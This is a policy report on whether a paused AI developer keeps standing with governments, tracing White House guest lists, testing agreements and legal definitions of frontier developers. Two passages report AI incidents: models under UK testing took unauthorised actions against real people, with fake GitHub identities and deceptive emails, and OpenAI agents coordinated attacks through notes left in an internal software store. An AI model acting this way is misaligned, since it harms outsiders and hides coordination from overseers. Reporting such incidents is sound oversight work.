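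Voters may care whether a law on frontier AI exists, but few will care how it defines a frontier model or which test results companies must report. If officials settle those details after the public has lost interest, the companies still training frontier models will also have the most current expertise to offer. But Simstich (2025) argues in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar* that specialist officials, too, are strongest when the public isn't paying attention, and may be able to resist business. The outcome may then depend on how much the government's own experts know about AI.

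### What studies of AI policy have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most direct study of how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts, most of them researchers or staff at think tanks and advocacy groups, plus one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

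Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which includes framing regulation as a threat in the race with China and publishing voluntary safety policies that officials may adopt as a model. Thirteen named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Nine named information management, and one expert gave the example of OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Seven mentioned status, meaning the respect officials give to technical expertise and famous executives.

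A pause would affect some of these methods more than others. A developer could go on publishing safety policies and holding dinners, but it would have less new information to manage, and its chief executive might lose some glamour. Wei and colleagues counted how often experts mentioned each method but did not measure how well any of them worked. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

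A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested whether companies overwhelm officials with evidence. It collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from American federal agencies, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

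That counts against the idea that businesses dominate public comments by supplying more evidence. It counts less against Bouwen's theory, because access goods are valuable when other people lack them, and a company cannot cite a test result that it has never published. The business commenters were also a much broader group than frontier developers. Still, the study suggests that a paused developer would compete with many other sources of published research.

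Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so partly to protect the rules in court. A developer could easily mistake these citations for influence.

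In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles for signs that companies were shaping regulation to serve their own interests. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to influence how people talk and think about AI, or violations and contentious interpretations of existing laws. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. News coverage is a poor source on quiet politics, because reporters are less likely to learn what companies settle in private. A count of attempts also cannot show whether governments would have decided differently without them.

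### Where the theories disagree

Lindblom argues that a company has standing with policymakers mainly because they depend on it. Bouwen attributes that standing mainly to the information the company provides, and Hall and Deardorff attribute it mainly to the company's agreement with policymakers. In ordinary times, any of the three theories would explain an invitation to a company like Anthropic.

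The White House event that Anthropic missed in 2025, after keeping its distance from the administration, is more informative. Agreement seems to have mattered more there than information or money, though Hall and Deardorff wrote about legislators rather than presidents. In the administration's reported response to Claude Mythos a few months later, information seems to have mattered more than disagreement. Perhaps governments favor the companies they like unless a company they dislike knows something alarming.

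The theories also don't predict how quickly a company would lose its standing, which is what a developer planning a pause most needs to know. For example, an alliance with a legislator might last until the next election, or it might end the day the company stops training models.

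## Which companies governments invited, 2023 to 2026

If governments consult AI developers because those developers lead on capability, the guest lists for official meetings should match the capability rankings. The list for a White House meeting in May 2023 nearly did. Later lists were mostly longer and depended more on company size, nationality and politics.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as frontier developers on every date below because each had a model at or near the top. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are borderline from 2024 on because their models moved in and out of the leading group. (xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026.) Microsoft does not count because it mattered mainly as a seller of OpenAI's models.

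| Event | Organisers' stated criterion | Who came | Guests not at the frontier | Frontier developers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023: White House meeting | Companies "at the forefront of AI innovation" | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Microsoft | None |
| 21 July 2023: White House commitments | "Leading AI companies" | The same four, Amazon, Inflection, Meta | Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft | None |
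| 12 September 2023: second round of commitments | More leading AI companies | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | All eight | None (all three signed in July) |
| September to December 2023: nine Senate forums | A foundation for bipartisan policy | At the first: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Musk, unions, civil rights groups and others | IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and others | Guests differed between forums |
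| 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley summit | Organisations already working on frontier risks | About 40 companies and related bodies | Most, including Salesforce and Sony | None |
| 26 April 2024: US homeland security board | Advice on AI in critical infrastructure | 22 members, 13 of them from companies | Ten of the 13 companies, including Delta Air Lines | None (Meta and xAI also absent) |
| 21 May 2024: Seoul commitments | Developers of frontier AI | 16 companies | Most, including IBM, Naver and Samsung | None |
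| 26 July 2024: third round of White House commitments | As in earlier rounds | Apple | Apple | None (all three signed in 2023) |
| September 2024 to July 2025: drafting of the EU code | Open call, with separate workshops for makers of general-purpose models | Nearly 1,000 participants | Almost all | None |
| 10–11 February 2025: Paris summit | Broad participation | More than 1,000 participants | Almost all | None |
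| 4 September 2025: White House dinner | None | 33 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple | Most, including Figma and Oracle | Anthropic (xAI also absent) |
| February 2026: New Delhi summit | Broad participation, especially by developing countries | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others | Almost all, including India's Sarvam AI | None |
| 4 March 2026: White House pledge on power costs | "Leading AI and technology companies" | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | Anthropic |
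| 21 May 2026: planned signing of an executive order | None | Postponed; invitations went to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft | Microsoft | None (SpaceX not on the list) |
| 4 August 2026: White House meeting on model testing | Companies that might take part in the testing | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, smaller companies | Microsoft, Nvidia and the smaller companies | Google had an invitation; its attendance is unconfirmed |
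| 24 September 2026: state dinner for China's president | None | OpenAI, Google, Musk, Nvidia, Apple, Dell and others | Most | Anthropic (scheduling conflict) |
| 29 September 2026: White House lunch | None | 19 executives and investors from 18 companies | 13 of the 18 companies | None |

### Why the White House left out Meta in May 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which the White House (2023) described in its official readout as "four American companies at the forefront of AI innovation". The readout does not mention Meta. The only explanation for Meta's absence comes from an unnamed official, who told CNN that the White House had wanted companies "currently leading in the space", especially those with consumer products. Mollman (2023) gives the full remark in *The White House on why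 Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*, but the headline includes only the part about leading.

The part about consumer products explains Microsoft's invitation. Microsoft had no leading model of its own but had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. Few consumers had used Anthropic's Claude, but it was one of the best models available. Meta fell short on both counts, with no chatbot on the market and no model to match GPT-4. It planned to commercialise its generative AI only by December.

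This meeting is some of the best evidence for the capability account, because the White House passed over one of the largest companies in the world and invited a startup about two years old. But the meeting's purpose may also explain the choice. Officials wanted to share their concerns about risk and call on the companies to behave responsibly, an aim that Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) had reported two days earlier. A government that wants to warn the makers of a risky product will invite whoever is making it. A developer that had paused would need the warning less, and might lose its invitation for that reason even if officials still respected its judgement.

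The same administration had left out a market leader before. In August 2021, Tesla clearly led in electric cars, but it was absent when President Biden announced new targets for them. Asked about this, Biden's press secretary noted that the companies present were the three largest employers of United Auto Workers members. Musk has discouraged unions at Tesla.

### From four companies to sixteen

After an 11-week wait, Meta joined six other companies at the White House on 21 July 2023 to announce voluntary commitments on testing models, securing them and marking AI-generated content. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) called all seven "leading AI companies", but probably only three of them had a leading model. OpenAI had the best one, Anthropic had released Claude 2 ten days earlier, and Google had PaLM 2. Microsoft would be a fourth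 if selling OpenAI's model counts. Llama 2, which Meta had released that week, was very good for a model that anyone could download, but it was well behind GPT-4. Amazon and Inflection, a startup that made a chatbot called Pi, had also trained their own models, but these were not among the best.

The two startups with the least money and fewest staff, Anthropic and Inflection, may have valued the occasion most. They sent their chief executives, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sent presidents, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

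None of the eight companies that signed in September had a model to rival GPT-4. Nvidia sold chips, Scale AI prepared training data, and Adobe and Stability AI were known for image generators. Frontier developers made up three of the four companies at the May meeting, three of the seven signatories in July, three of 15 by September and three of 16 after Apple signed in July 2024. Meta released a much stronger model, Llama 3.1, a few days before Apple signed, so the last figure is arguably four of 16.

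This doesn't mean officials had stopped caring about capability. A government collecting promises has good reason to collect more, and each extra signature takes little effort. The order in which companies signed is more informative. The White House dealt with the leaders first, and later companies signed promises that others had already settled.

Some people also worried that early access would become a commercial advantage. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) reported that some experts and smaller competitors worried the regulation then under discussion could help OpenAI, Google and Microsoft by imposing costs that smaller companies could not afford.

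The Senate chose a more deliberate mix of guests. On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then its majority leader, held the first of nine forums that were closed to the public. All 100 senators could attend, and Fortune (2023) reported that the guests were almost two dozen technology executives, advocates, civil rights groups and labour leaders. Schumer wanted policy that both parties could pass, so he had reason to invite unions as well as companies. Some guests were presumably there to balance others, so the list is a poor guide to whose advice senators valued.

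### Summits, an advisory board and the EU code

Britain organised the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, around the risks of frontier models. Despite this narrow focus, the guests included Sony, Salesforce and the chip designer Arm, as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. No Chinese company appears on the published lists for White House meetings on AI. A developer can evidently have standing with one government but not another, regardless of its models.

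At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish how they would manage severe risks. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were clearly at the frontier. Nationality helps explain many of the other signatures. South Korea co-hosted the summit with Britain, and two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung, signed. So did Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Zhipu from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. This range of countries let the hosts present the agreement as global. Inflection also signed, although most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months earlier, so a company can still be included after losing the position that earned its place.

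The later summits were broad by design. The Paris summit in February 2025 drew more than 1,000 participants, and India used the New Delhi summit a year later to give developing countries a larger role. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attended both, but so did hundreds of organisations that had never trained a model. A developer that had paused frontier work could easily have attended, but its attendance would have been little evidence of influence.

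The US Department of Homeland Security used another test when it set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The board was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports, so companies that ran infrastructure had as strong a claim to a seat as companies that built models. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Delta Air Lines, the oil company Occidental Petroleum and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Meta was again absent, this time because the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose to leave out social media companies, which also excluded Musk, who owned X.

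In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including its AI Safety and Security Board. OpenAI and Anthropic lost their seats on the board, as did Delta, although both AI developers were still at the frontier.

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models may be more encouraging for a developer considering a pause. The European Commission issued an open call in 2024, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. Companies that made general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the independent experts writing the code. A company needed to make such a model to get into those workshops, but the model didn't have to be one of the best. (A model's training compute determines whether its maker has extra duties under the EU's AI Act.) A developer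 that stopped training but kept selling its existing models in Europe would still be among the companies the code was for.

Companies given this kind of access did not have to accept the result. Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Anthropic's changing place at the White House

President Trump gave no criterion for the guests at his White House dinner on 4 September 2025, but according to PBS, he went around the table asking executives how much they were investing in the country. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Tim Cook of Apple both said $600 billion, and Sundar Pichai of Google said $250 billion. This is close to what Lindblom would have expected, because he argued that governments give business leaders a privileged role in policy when the economy depends on their investment.

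Investment does not explain the whole list, though. Smith (2025), in *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump's high-profile tech dinner*, names everyone present, including Trump. Only four of the 33 came from a frontier developer, two from OpenAI and two from Google. The others included the chief executive of a small peptide company, the founder of a doorbell company, and Trump's pollster and fundraiser. Sherwood News' *Here are the Trump ties among the tech leaders* reports that many of the guests had donated to Trump, supported him publicly or worked for him.

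Nobody from Anthropic attended. Three months later, Leicht wrote that the company had missed out on an invitation to a high-level White House event on AI, probably meaning this one. Anthropic's absence alone doesn't prove that it wasn't invited, since Musk was also absent and said that the White House had invited him.

Anthropic was at the frontier, and investors had just valued it at $183 billion, so if the White House did leave it out, neither its models nor its size can have been the reason. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, draws on a *Wall Street Journal* profile to describe a political quarrel. Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, and Anthropic had hired three officials from the Biden administration. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, took the hiring as a sign that the company would not support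 his agenda.

The events of early 2026 show the effect of politics more clearly, because they happened within days of each other. In late February the White House named Anthropic among the leading data centre and AI companies it would host on 4 March to sign a pledge on electricity costs (Renshaw and Kearney, 2026, *White House to host Big Tech in pledge*). On 27 February, at the end of a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology because it would not allow the military unrestricted use of it (Majumdar and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Trump bans AI firm Anthropic from federal agencies*). Seven companies signed the pledge the following week, and Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) does not list Anthropic among them.

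Anthropic may have withdrawn, but the timing suggests that it lost its place because of the dispute. Its models had not become worse in those few days. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) still described the guests as "America's leading AI and technology companies", which suggests that official descriptions do not reliably show how officials choose guests.

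Anthropic was back in talks with the administration within seven weeks. On 17 April, Amodei took part in a meeting that the White House called "productive and constructive". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), the administration wanted wider access to Claude Mythos, the model that had found long-hidden security flaws. Of all the lists and meetings since May 2023, this one is the strongest evidence for the capability account. Officials set aside a serious political grievance because Anthropic had something they wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. A developer that paused could count on the same treatment only while its last model still had unusual capabilities, which recent evidence suggests would be a matter of months.

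From then on the US government invited Anthropic regularly. In May the White House invited it to the signing of an executive order on frontier models, together with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In August Anthropic attended a meeting on how the government would test such models. Amodei missed the state dinner for China's president on 24 September, this time because of a scheduling conflict, and Trump responded by personally inviting him to a private dinner. The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026) listed Altman, Pichai and Musk as expected guests at the state dinner.

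Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, saw the private dinner as a sign that relations were improving. But days earlier, Trump's allies had circulated talking points about the oddities of effective altruism, a charitable movement worried about AI, and about Amodei's role in it. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that when Anthropic first suggested a meeting, some people advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. Such objections have nothing to do with a company's models, and a developer planning a pause could hardly predict them.

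### Which companies kept their invitations

Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, invited a broad group to lunch on 29 September 2026. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) names 19 guests from 18 companies, besides the government officials. Five of the companies were at or near the frontier, if Meta and SpaceX are counted along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rest included four chipmakers, three investment firms, and companies that sell cybersecurity or business software.

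Comparing this list with the signers of the 2023 White House commitments gives a rough idea of which companies keep getting invited. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 had someone at the lunch, if Jeff Bezos counts for Amazon, which he founded. Amazon and Microsoft were among the six, though neither had ever had the best model. The seventh, Inflection, was small, and its model had been overtaken. Of the eight companies that signed in September 2023, only Nvidia and Palantir had someone at the lunch.

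Large companies seem able to keep their access to the White House without a leading model, while small ones do not. That would help Anthropic if it paused, because it is now a large company and would at first be more like Microsoft than Inflection. But Adobe, Apple, IBM and Salesforce are also large, and none of them appears on the lunch list. A single lunch is also weak evidence, because anyone can miss one over a scheduling conflict.

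It is hard to tell from these lists how much capability mattered apart from size and nationality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and by 2026 all three were enormous. The best comparison is from 2023, when Anthropic was small with a very good model and Meta was huge with a weaker one. Capability counted for more than size that May, when the list included Anthropic but not Meta, but by July both companies were on it. No other small company has had one of the best models since, so the comparison hasn't been repeated.

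Invitations also seem to depend on the subject of the meeting. The long guest lists of 2025 and 2026 were mostly for dinners, pledges and photographs. When the White House was preparing to sign an order on frontier models in May 2026, it invited only five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments now invite more companies to events on AI in general, but still fairly few when the subject is the rules that a paused developer would most want to change.

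### Invitations and decisions

That order also shows that an invitation can have little to do with influence. The White House gave the five companies a day's notice of the signing ceremony, planned for 21 May. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Altman could not come, and their absence reportedly contributed to a postponement (SiliconANGLE 2026, citing *Politico*). In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) attribute the delay to a few last-minute calls, which they found remarkable because the order was already so deferential to the industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Whoever made those calls had more effect on the government's timing than an invitation to watch the signing could have given them.

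Companies have attended other events without getting what they wanted. Amodei went to the Paris summit in February 2025 and afterwards called it a missed opportunity, saying the discussion had not kept up with the speed and risks of the technology. The White House commitments of 2023 may, in turn, have had little effect on the companies. An official told reporters that the commitments would change the companies' existing practices only "in some cases". After the companies' first visit, the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at their request, which suggests they had some influence over the agenda, though that is far less than influence over a law.

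The meeting of 4 August 2026 was different because companies had to attend to learn what they might want to change. Trump's order, which he eventually issued on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were invited. Forlini (2026) explains in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration showed its draft to the companies at the meeting and had no plans to publish it. Outside experts therefore could not comment on the draft.

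Exclusion from a meeting like that would hurt a paused developer far more than missing a dinner. Nvidia and several smaller companies attended without having a frontier model, so the White House did not reserve its draft for the leading developers. But the framework concerned unreleased models, and a developer that had stopped training would soon have none to submit.

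## Who tests models with governments

Under testing agreements, developers let government institutes examine their models. These agreements should depend on capability more than meeting invitations do, because a government can invite almost any company to a meeting but can only test models that exist.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart do most of the government testing of AI models. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

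### How a testing agreement works

The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They are memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the exchange, and later agreements and tests have filled in some details:

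1. The developer gives the institute access to each major new model, both before and after release. Developers that signed in 2026 may provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see what a model is able to do, including things it would normally refuse.
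2. The institute tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and looks for ways around its safeguards.
3. The institute tells the developer what it found and suggests improvements. The US institute planned to do this with its British counterpart.
4. Either side may publish some of the results.

NIST's announcement gives no rules for publishing results. The two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. The Claude report came out four weeks after the model, so outsiders could not have used it to argue against the release. Developers have published results too. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on the market, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

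For about 20 months, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with announced American testing agreements, until the institute added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Google was at the frontier all that time, so having a leading model does not guarantee an agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the two older agreements "ongoing".

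Those agreements had survived a change of president. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Anthropic's had also outlasted Trump's February 2026 order to phase out the company's technology, which suggests that such agreements depend more on a company's models than invitations do.

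The UK institute has also relied mainly on developers' cooperation, but it still disclosed a July 2026 incident that was awkward for two of them and for itself. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks, and had given them internet access and deliberately turned off some safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

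Other governments have sought access to particular models. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic that covered Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Europe had no comparable model of its own to study.

### The American framework for unreleased models

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second route, separate from the institute's agreements. Under the order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may do three things:

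- It may ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
- It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security.
- It may help officials choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners. The public may get it later still.

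Under the order, whether a model is covered depends on its hacking ability. Agencies must develop a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are covered. The framework that officials showed to companies in August seems to add further conditions. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

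If officials judge "state of the art" by comparison with the current best models, a paused developer's models would stop qualifying as rivals passed them. A fixed threshold for hacking ability would instead cover any model above it, however many better ones existed. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, although officials told companies they were considering adding them (Daily Signal, 2026).

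It is unclear which companies take part. Nolan reports that those at the White House meeting of 4 August agreed to the framework, but this does not mean that they have submitted models. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participants, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer, because they knew too little about the framework.

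The White House has resisted several attempts to find out more. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that over 25 organisations from the left and right asked it to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages in September, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public still does not know which models the government has reviewed, who the trusted partners are, or whether they include foreign governments.

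Developers, too, may learn little about how officials evaluated their models, and they have few ways to challenge a decision that a model is covered. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that the order also sets no deadlines for the government to respond.

### Whether the framework is voluntary

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order authorises no mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, relying mainly on two events. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Sam Altman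 called this bad news, since OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Officials cleared a broad release 12 days after the limited one.

Both events happened before the framework was ready, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. But after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). If so, a developer that has paused misses a chance to earn some goodwill, because it has no new model to submit.

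The episode also suggests that a testing agreement brings limited influence. OpenAI and Anthropic had each had one for almost two years. The institute belongs to the same department that restricted Anthropic's models. OpenAI showed officials its plans in advance and still had to change them.

### What a paused developer could still offer

A developer that paused might have an unreleased model in reserve. That model would be the most valuable thing it could give an institute, but the developer could do this only once. The model might not fit the American framework, because officials reportedly want models as close to release as possible, and a developer that had paused out of fear of its newest model would presumably have no release date. The institute's own agreements look more flexible, since they cover joint research as well as tests before release.

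A paused developer's older models would stay useful to the institutes for longer. Both institutes have studied models after release, and the UK tests of July 2026 suggest there is still plenty to learn from them. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in June, and the institute's researchers still do not fully understand why it and Mythos 5 turned to real targets. But an institute can often test an older model without the developer's help. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which testers could download because the Chinese company Z.ai had released it with open weights. A paused developer could also offer versions with the safeguards removed, or records of how it trained the model, but these would be less useful once models that anyone could download were equally capable.

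Incident data is harder to replace, because often only the developer has it. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers explained how its agents came to attack other companies. During tests of an unreleased model, agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software. Nolan describes how the notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. No outside tester could have reconstructed this without OpenAI's records. NIST has since published practices for preparing for and responding to training and evaluation incidents, but little public evidence shows how much institutes use developers' own incident data.

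A paused developer would still collect reports of incidents from its customers, but it would have fewer incidents of the kind OpenAI described, which arise while a company is testing something new. It could also use its existing models to find flaws in other people's software. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators can work with the government to find and repair such flaws. A model with unusual hacking ability would be useful there until other models matched it.

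Staff expertise and safety research depend least on having a new model. The 2024 agreements included joint work on measuring and reducing risks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with the UK institute that covered shared data and joint publications as well as access to models. A paused developer that moved its capability researchers to safety, as Irving suggests, could do more of this work than before. The institutes would have reason to welcome this work as long as it applied to newer models.

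### Routes for organisations without a frontier model

Several organisations without a frontier model already work with the institutes. The US institute's consortium had more than 200 members when it started in February 2024, including universities, civil society groups and companies from many industries, and they were to help develop guidelines and testing methods. A developer that had paused could do this as easily as any other member, but being one of 200 members is a weak form of access.

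The nonprofit METR also belonged to the consortium, but it gets its most valuable information from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let it test models before release. A paused developer would struggle to get the same access, because companies would be reluctant to show unreleased models to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public.

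Scale AI's arrangement is a better precedent, because the company builds tests for AI models but does not make a frontier model. It signed a research agreement with the US institute in February 2025. According to SSTI, the institute's mandate has covered agreements with evaluators as well as developers since that year. Scale had had contacts at the institute since its first months. When Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, the government chose chemistry.

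The result was DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and Scale keeps them secret so that developers cannot train models to pass. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question was potentially dangerous. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

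A paused developer would have the staff to build tests like these and could check them on its own models first. It would also have a motive to write tests that its competitors fail, which is less of a concern with Scale. Officials could reduce this problem by choosing the topics themselves, as they did for DualChem, and by asking other experts to review the questions. But the work is slow, and the leading models changed many times in the 20 months between the start of Scale's partnership and its first benchmark.

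### What contact with testers is worth

An organisation mostly deals with technical staff, whichever route it takes. Under the June order, agencies must consult NIST when they design the framework, but the NSA's director has the final say on which models it covers. A company could work closely with the US institute and have no contact with the people making that decision.

Technical work can still affect policy indirectly, because officials need some way to decide whether a model is dangerous. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. If regulators later adopt such methods, whoever helped write them will have had some influence on the rules. Anyone can send comments, so a developer could take part years after its last training run. However, it would be advising on how to measure a risk,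 while someone else decided how much risk to allow. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, made the same distinction when he told FedScoop that policy decisions had to be the government's.

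## How laws and industry bodies define a frontier developer

There is no universal definition of a frontier model (AI Governance Handbook, *Frontier Models*, 2026), but most definitions in use are one of two types. The first is a fixed threshold, usually an amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer that has passed a fixed threshold stays above it whatever its rivals do. The second is a relative definition, which compares a developer's models with the best current ones, so a developer that stops improving its models can cease to meet it. Laws mostly use fixed thresholds, while summits and industry bodies tend to use relative definitions.

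### The European threshold and the 2023 American order

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm large enough to affect the whole EU market. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Applying this relative definition directly would mean ranking every model on the market, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

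A developer that reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold. The rules require companies to evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A developer that stopped training would keep these duties for as long as it kept its models on the European market. It might try to escape them under the relative part of the definition by arguing that an ageing model no longer matched the most advanced ones, but this would be an awkward argument for a company that had paused because it thought AI dangerous.

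President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 FLOP, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American states have since copied the 10^26 figure into their own laws.

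They did not copy the rest of the wording. The order applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models. A developer that had stopped training and said so could have argued that it no longer had to report anything. So even a law with a fixed threshold can stop covering a developer that pauses, if the law applies to what companies are currently doing.

### California's SB 53

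California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines frontier developers by what they have done. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving a model after its main training run.

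This definition sets no time limit, so a developer that trained one such model in 2025 will still be a frontier developer in 2035 unless the legislature changes the law. A company that abandoned its first large training run halfway might no longer qualify, because an unfinished run counts only if the company "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold.

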